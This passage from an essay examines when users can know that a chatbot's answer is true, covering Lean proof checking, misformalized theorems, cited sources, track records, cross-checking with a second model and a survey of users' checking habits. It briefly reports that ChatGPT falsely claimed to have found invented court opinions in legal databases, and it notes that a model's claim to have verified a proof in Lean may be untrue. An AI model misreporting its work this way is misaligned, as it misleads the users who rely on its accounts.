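In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it a generator–verifier gap. They point out that most open problems in mathematics have no such gap, because those problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a computer can test. A program that tests an object can also confirm only that it has the required properties, not that no such object exists. Similarly, if the model had answered that 1,022,117 has no factors, no single multiplication could have shown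 that it was right.

### Proofs checked by computer

Proof assistants such as Lean extend easy checking to general statements. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the program checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated. John, who overheard the last line of a long deduction but couldn't follow the rest, can run the checker without understanding the proof. If random sampling introduced an error that broke the argument, the check would fail.

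John still has to know what the theorem states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous for a user, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

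*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a collection of open problems written in Lean, calls a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one a misformalization. Models can miss these in their own work. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, the AI system helping to write the code reviewed three wrong statements repeatedly without catching the errors. It kept failing to finish the proofs and suggested ever larger changes to them, until a person found counterexamples to the statements.

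Users may also assume that the code proves more than it was meant to. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by a model, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with code, and in about 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

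Confirming what a formal statement means can take expertise. Formally stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. Adamczewski and Bloom reduce the problem by fixing the statements in advance. Bloom, a mathematician, reviewed the statements that a program had translated into Lean, and their checker accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the approved statement. A user can then rely on Bloom for what the theorem means and on Lean for whether it is true, and neither depends on which answer the model happens to sample.

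Someone also has to run the check. When a model writes "I have verified this in Lean", that sentence is sampled too, and a user who believes it without running the code is trusting the model again. After Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a blogger tried to compile the 13 million lines of code, but the computer ran out of memory. The blogger declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

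### Knowing enough to rule out mistakes

Few everyday questions come with a calculation or a formal proof, but a user who doesn't know the answer may still know something about it. Suppose a visitor can't remember the capital of Australia but knows it isn't Sydney, because they once gave that answer in a quiz and got it wrong. They ask the model and it answers "Canberra". In our example, the only other possible answer was "Sydney", which they would have rejected, so they could not easily have formed a false belief, even if we count a one in a thousand draw as a close possibility. They still learned something from the answer, because they had not ruled out Melbourne, Perth or Hobart.

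This user escapes the dilemma. They did not know enough to answer the question themselves, but their belief no longer depends on luck in sampling. Their own knowledge also helps explain why they avoided error, as Pritchard requires.

Partial knowledge can help a user check an answer even when the model is unreliable. A hiker might remember only that the 2016 survey put Mount Bartle Frere below 1,620 metres. They would reject "1,622 metres", which the old OpenAI model gave about 24% of the time. All other wrong answers together had a probability of about 1%, so the odds that an accepted answer is right are at least 73 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 for a user who accepts every answer. Most of the answer's credibility comes from the hiker's memory, although that memory alone would never have given them the figure 1,611.

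This works only when the user knows enough to rule out the mistakes the model is likely to make. Knowing that the capital isn't Perth wouldn't help, because the model was never going to answer "Perth". Users seldom know which mistakes are likely, so they may be safe from error without knowing it.

### Reading what the model cites

When a model cites a page, the user can read it. If the page supports the answer, the user's belief now rests on the page, and they know the answer if the page is good enough to give knowledge to any reader. The model's random sampling affected which page they opened, but not what it contained. Like the woman who happened to pass her colleague's door at the right moment, they were lucky only in getting the evidence.

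The user does have to open the page. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT if the opinions existed, it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not search. Looking in one of those databases would have shown the lawyers that the opinions didn't exist.

Reading one page may not be enough when sources disagree. A user who asks for the height of Mount Bartle Frere might open a page that gives 1,611 metres on one run and a government website with the outdated figure on another. To keep their conclusion from depending on which page they opened, they would have to compare several pages or notice that one reports a newer survey.

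Magnus asks why anyone who plans to also consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One reason is that the chatbot may have found those sources. A user who couldn't have named the relevant court opinion can still read it and see whether it supports the claim. But this saves less work when there is a lot to read. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to check. A user who compares a summary of twenty papers with all twenty originals has done much of the work they hoped to avoid.

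Users may check only a few of the claims in a text. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model this choice and find that passing such a check is weaker evidence that the whole text is correct as the text gets longer, especially when errors are rare. For example, suppose a text is equally likely to contain one false claim or none. If a user checks five claims out of ten and finds them all true, the chance that the whole text is free of errors rises from 50% to 67%. If they check five out of a hundred, it rises only to 51%.

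### Track records

A user could test the model beforehand instead of checking each answer. Suppose they compare 300 of its answers about capitals with an atlas and find no mistakes. A model that was wrong one time in a hundred would have less than a 5% chance of doing so well, so they have good evidence that this model is more accurate than that. But the evidence is about how often bad draws occur, like a lottery ticket holder's excellent evidence that nearly all tickets lose. A track record gives users a good reason to rely on the model, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks that even a rare bad draw prevents knowledge.

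A track record on familiar questions may also be a poor guide to unfamiliar ones. Magnus notes that it would be a coincidence if an ordinary expert's knowledge ended exactly where the user's does. This is less of a coincidence with a language model, because the facts users can most easily test it on are those that many people have written about, and it is most likely to get those right.

Building the track record from the model's own answers would be worse. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described this mistake in 2000, using a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes its reading, then relies on that reading alone to note how much petrol is in the tank. The two always match, so she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In the same way, a user could ask a chatbot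 for 300 capitals, believe every answer, and conclude that it had been right 300 times, even if half the answers were wrong.

Vogel's example is a problem for any theory on which a reliable source can give people knowledge even if they have no evidence that it is reliable. If the user knows each of the 300 answers simply because the model is reliable, it is hard to explain why they can't use those answers as evidence that it is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which people can learn from a source, including their own eyes, before they know that it is reliable.

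A single answer can raise a similar worry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* gives the example of Bobby, who sees what looks like a zebra at the zoo. His son asks how he knows it isn't a cleverly disguised mule, and Bobby answers that it's a zebra, so it can't be a mule. A chatbot's user could reason just as badly that Australia's capital is Canberra and the model answered "Canberra", so this can't have been a bad draw. Philosophers disagree about whether such arguments can support their conclusions at all, but the arguments would not persuade anyone who already doubted the answer.

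### Asking another model

A second model can also act as a filter, and it can catch a mistake that the first one makes on every run. But it works much less well if both models learned the same mistakes. If every website gave the outdated height for Mount Bartle Frere, models from two different companies would probably both repeat it. The second model would then accept false answers much as the user does who accepts 70% of them because they sound right.

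*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) raises the same difficulty for a model that checks its own work. Such a model can't detect errors it makes consistently, and checking requires the same abilities as answering. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) finds that this difficulty applies to only some questions. Some false claims are easy to detect because they conflict with arithmetic, a cited source or a formal rule. Recognising others takes about as much expertise as producing the right answer. According to the paper, AI systems check most successfully when they use external evidence or tools. A second model that looks up the survey of the mountain is therefore more useful than one that only gives an opinion on the first model's answer.

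### What users say they check

The case against knowledge applies to people who believe a chatbot without other support, so it matters how many people do that. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. The survey also asked which kinds of output they always verify, and allowed more than one answer.

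| Kind of output | Share who say they always verify it |
|---|---|
| Facts | 68.0% |
| Numbers | 51.6% |
| Work-related output | 47.7% |
| Creative ideas | 36.6% |

Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to report checking them (the correlation was 0.01).

These figures probably overstate how much people check, because they are self-reported and many people would like to say they check. The respondents came from online communities interested in technology. More than half were aged 18 to 24, about 70% were students, and three quarters worked in or studied computing or engineering. Even in this group, nearly a third did not say that they always verify facts, and almost half did not say so for numbers, which are often easy to recalculate.

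The survey also didn't measure whether the checks were independent of the model. Someone who asked the chatbot "Are you sure?" might have reported double-checking. When Pyae asked what would let users feel confident without checking, the most common request was for sources, though one respondent answered, "Nothing. This is an inherently probabilistic tool."

### Questions that are still hard to check

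Users have no good way to check some answers. They may not find any page that gives an obscure person's birthday, for example. It's also hard to confirm that something doesn't exist. A single study would disprove the answer that nobody has ever tested a certain drug on children, but no single page could confirm it. For questions like these, the best evidence a user can usually get is the model's good track record on similar ones. Whether the user then knows the answer depends on whether a rare wrong sample counts as a close possibility.

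Answers that call for expert judgement are hard to check for a different reason: the user may have the evidence but be unable to use it. A tenant who asks whether a clause in their lease is enforceable can look up the law the model cites and confirm that it exists. They still have to decide whether it applies to their lease, which is what they wanted the model to tell them.
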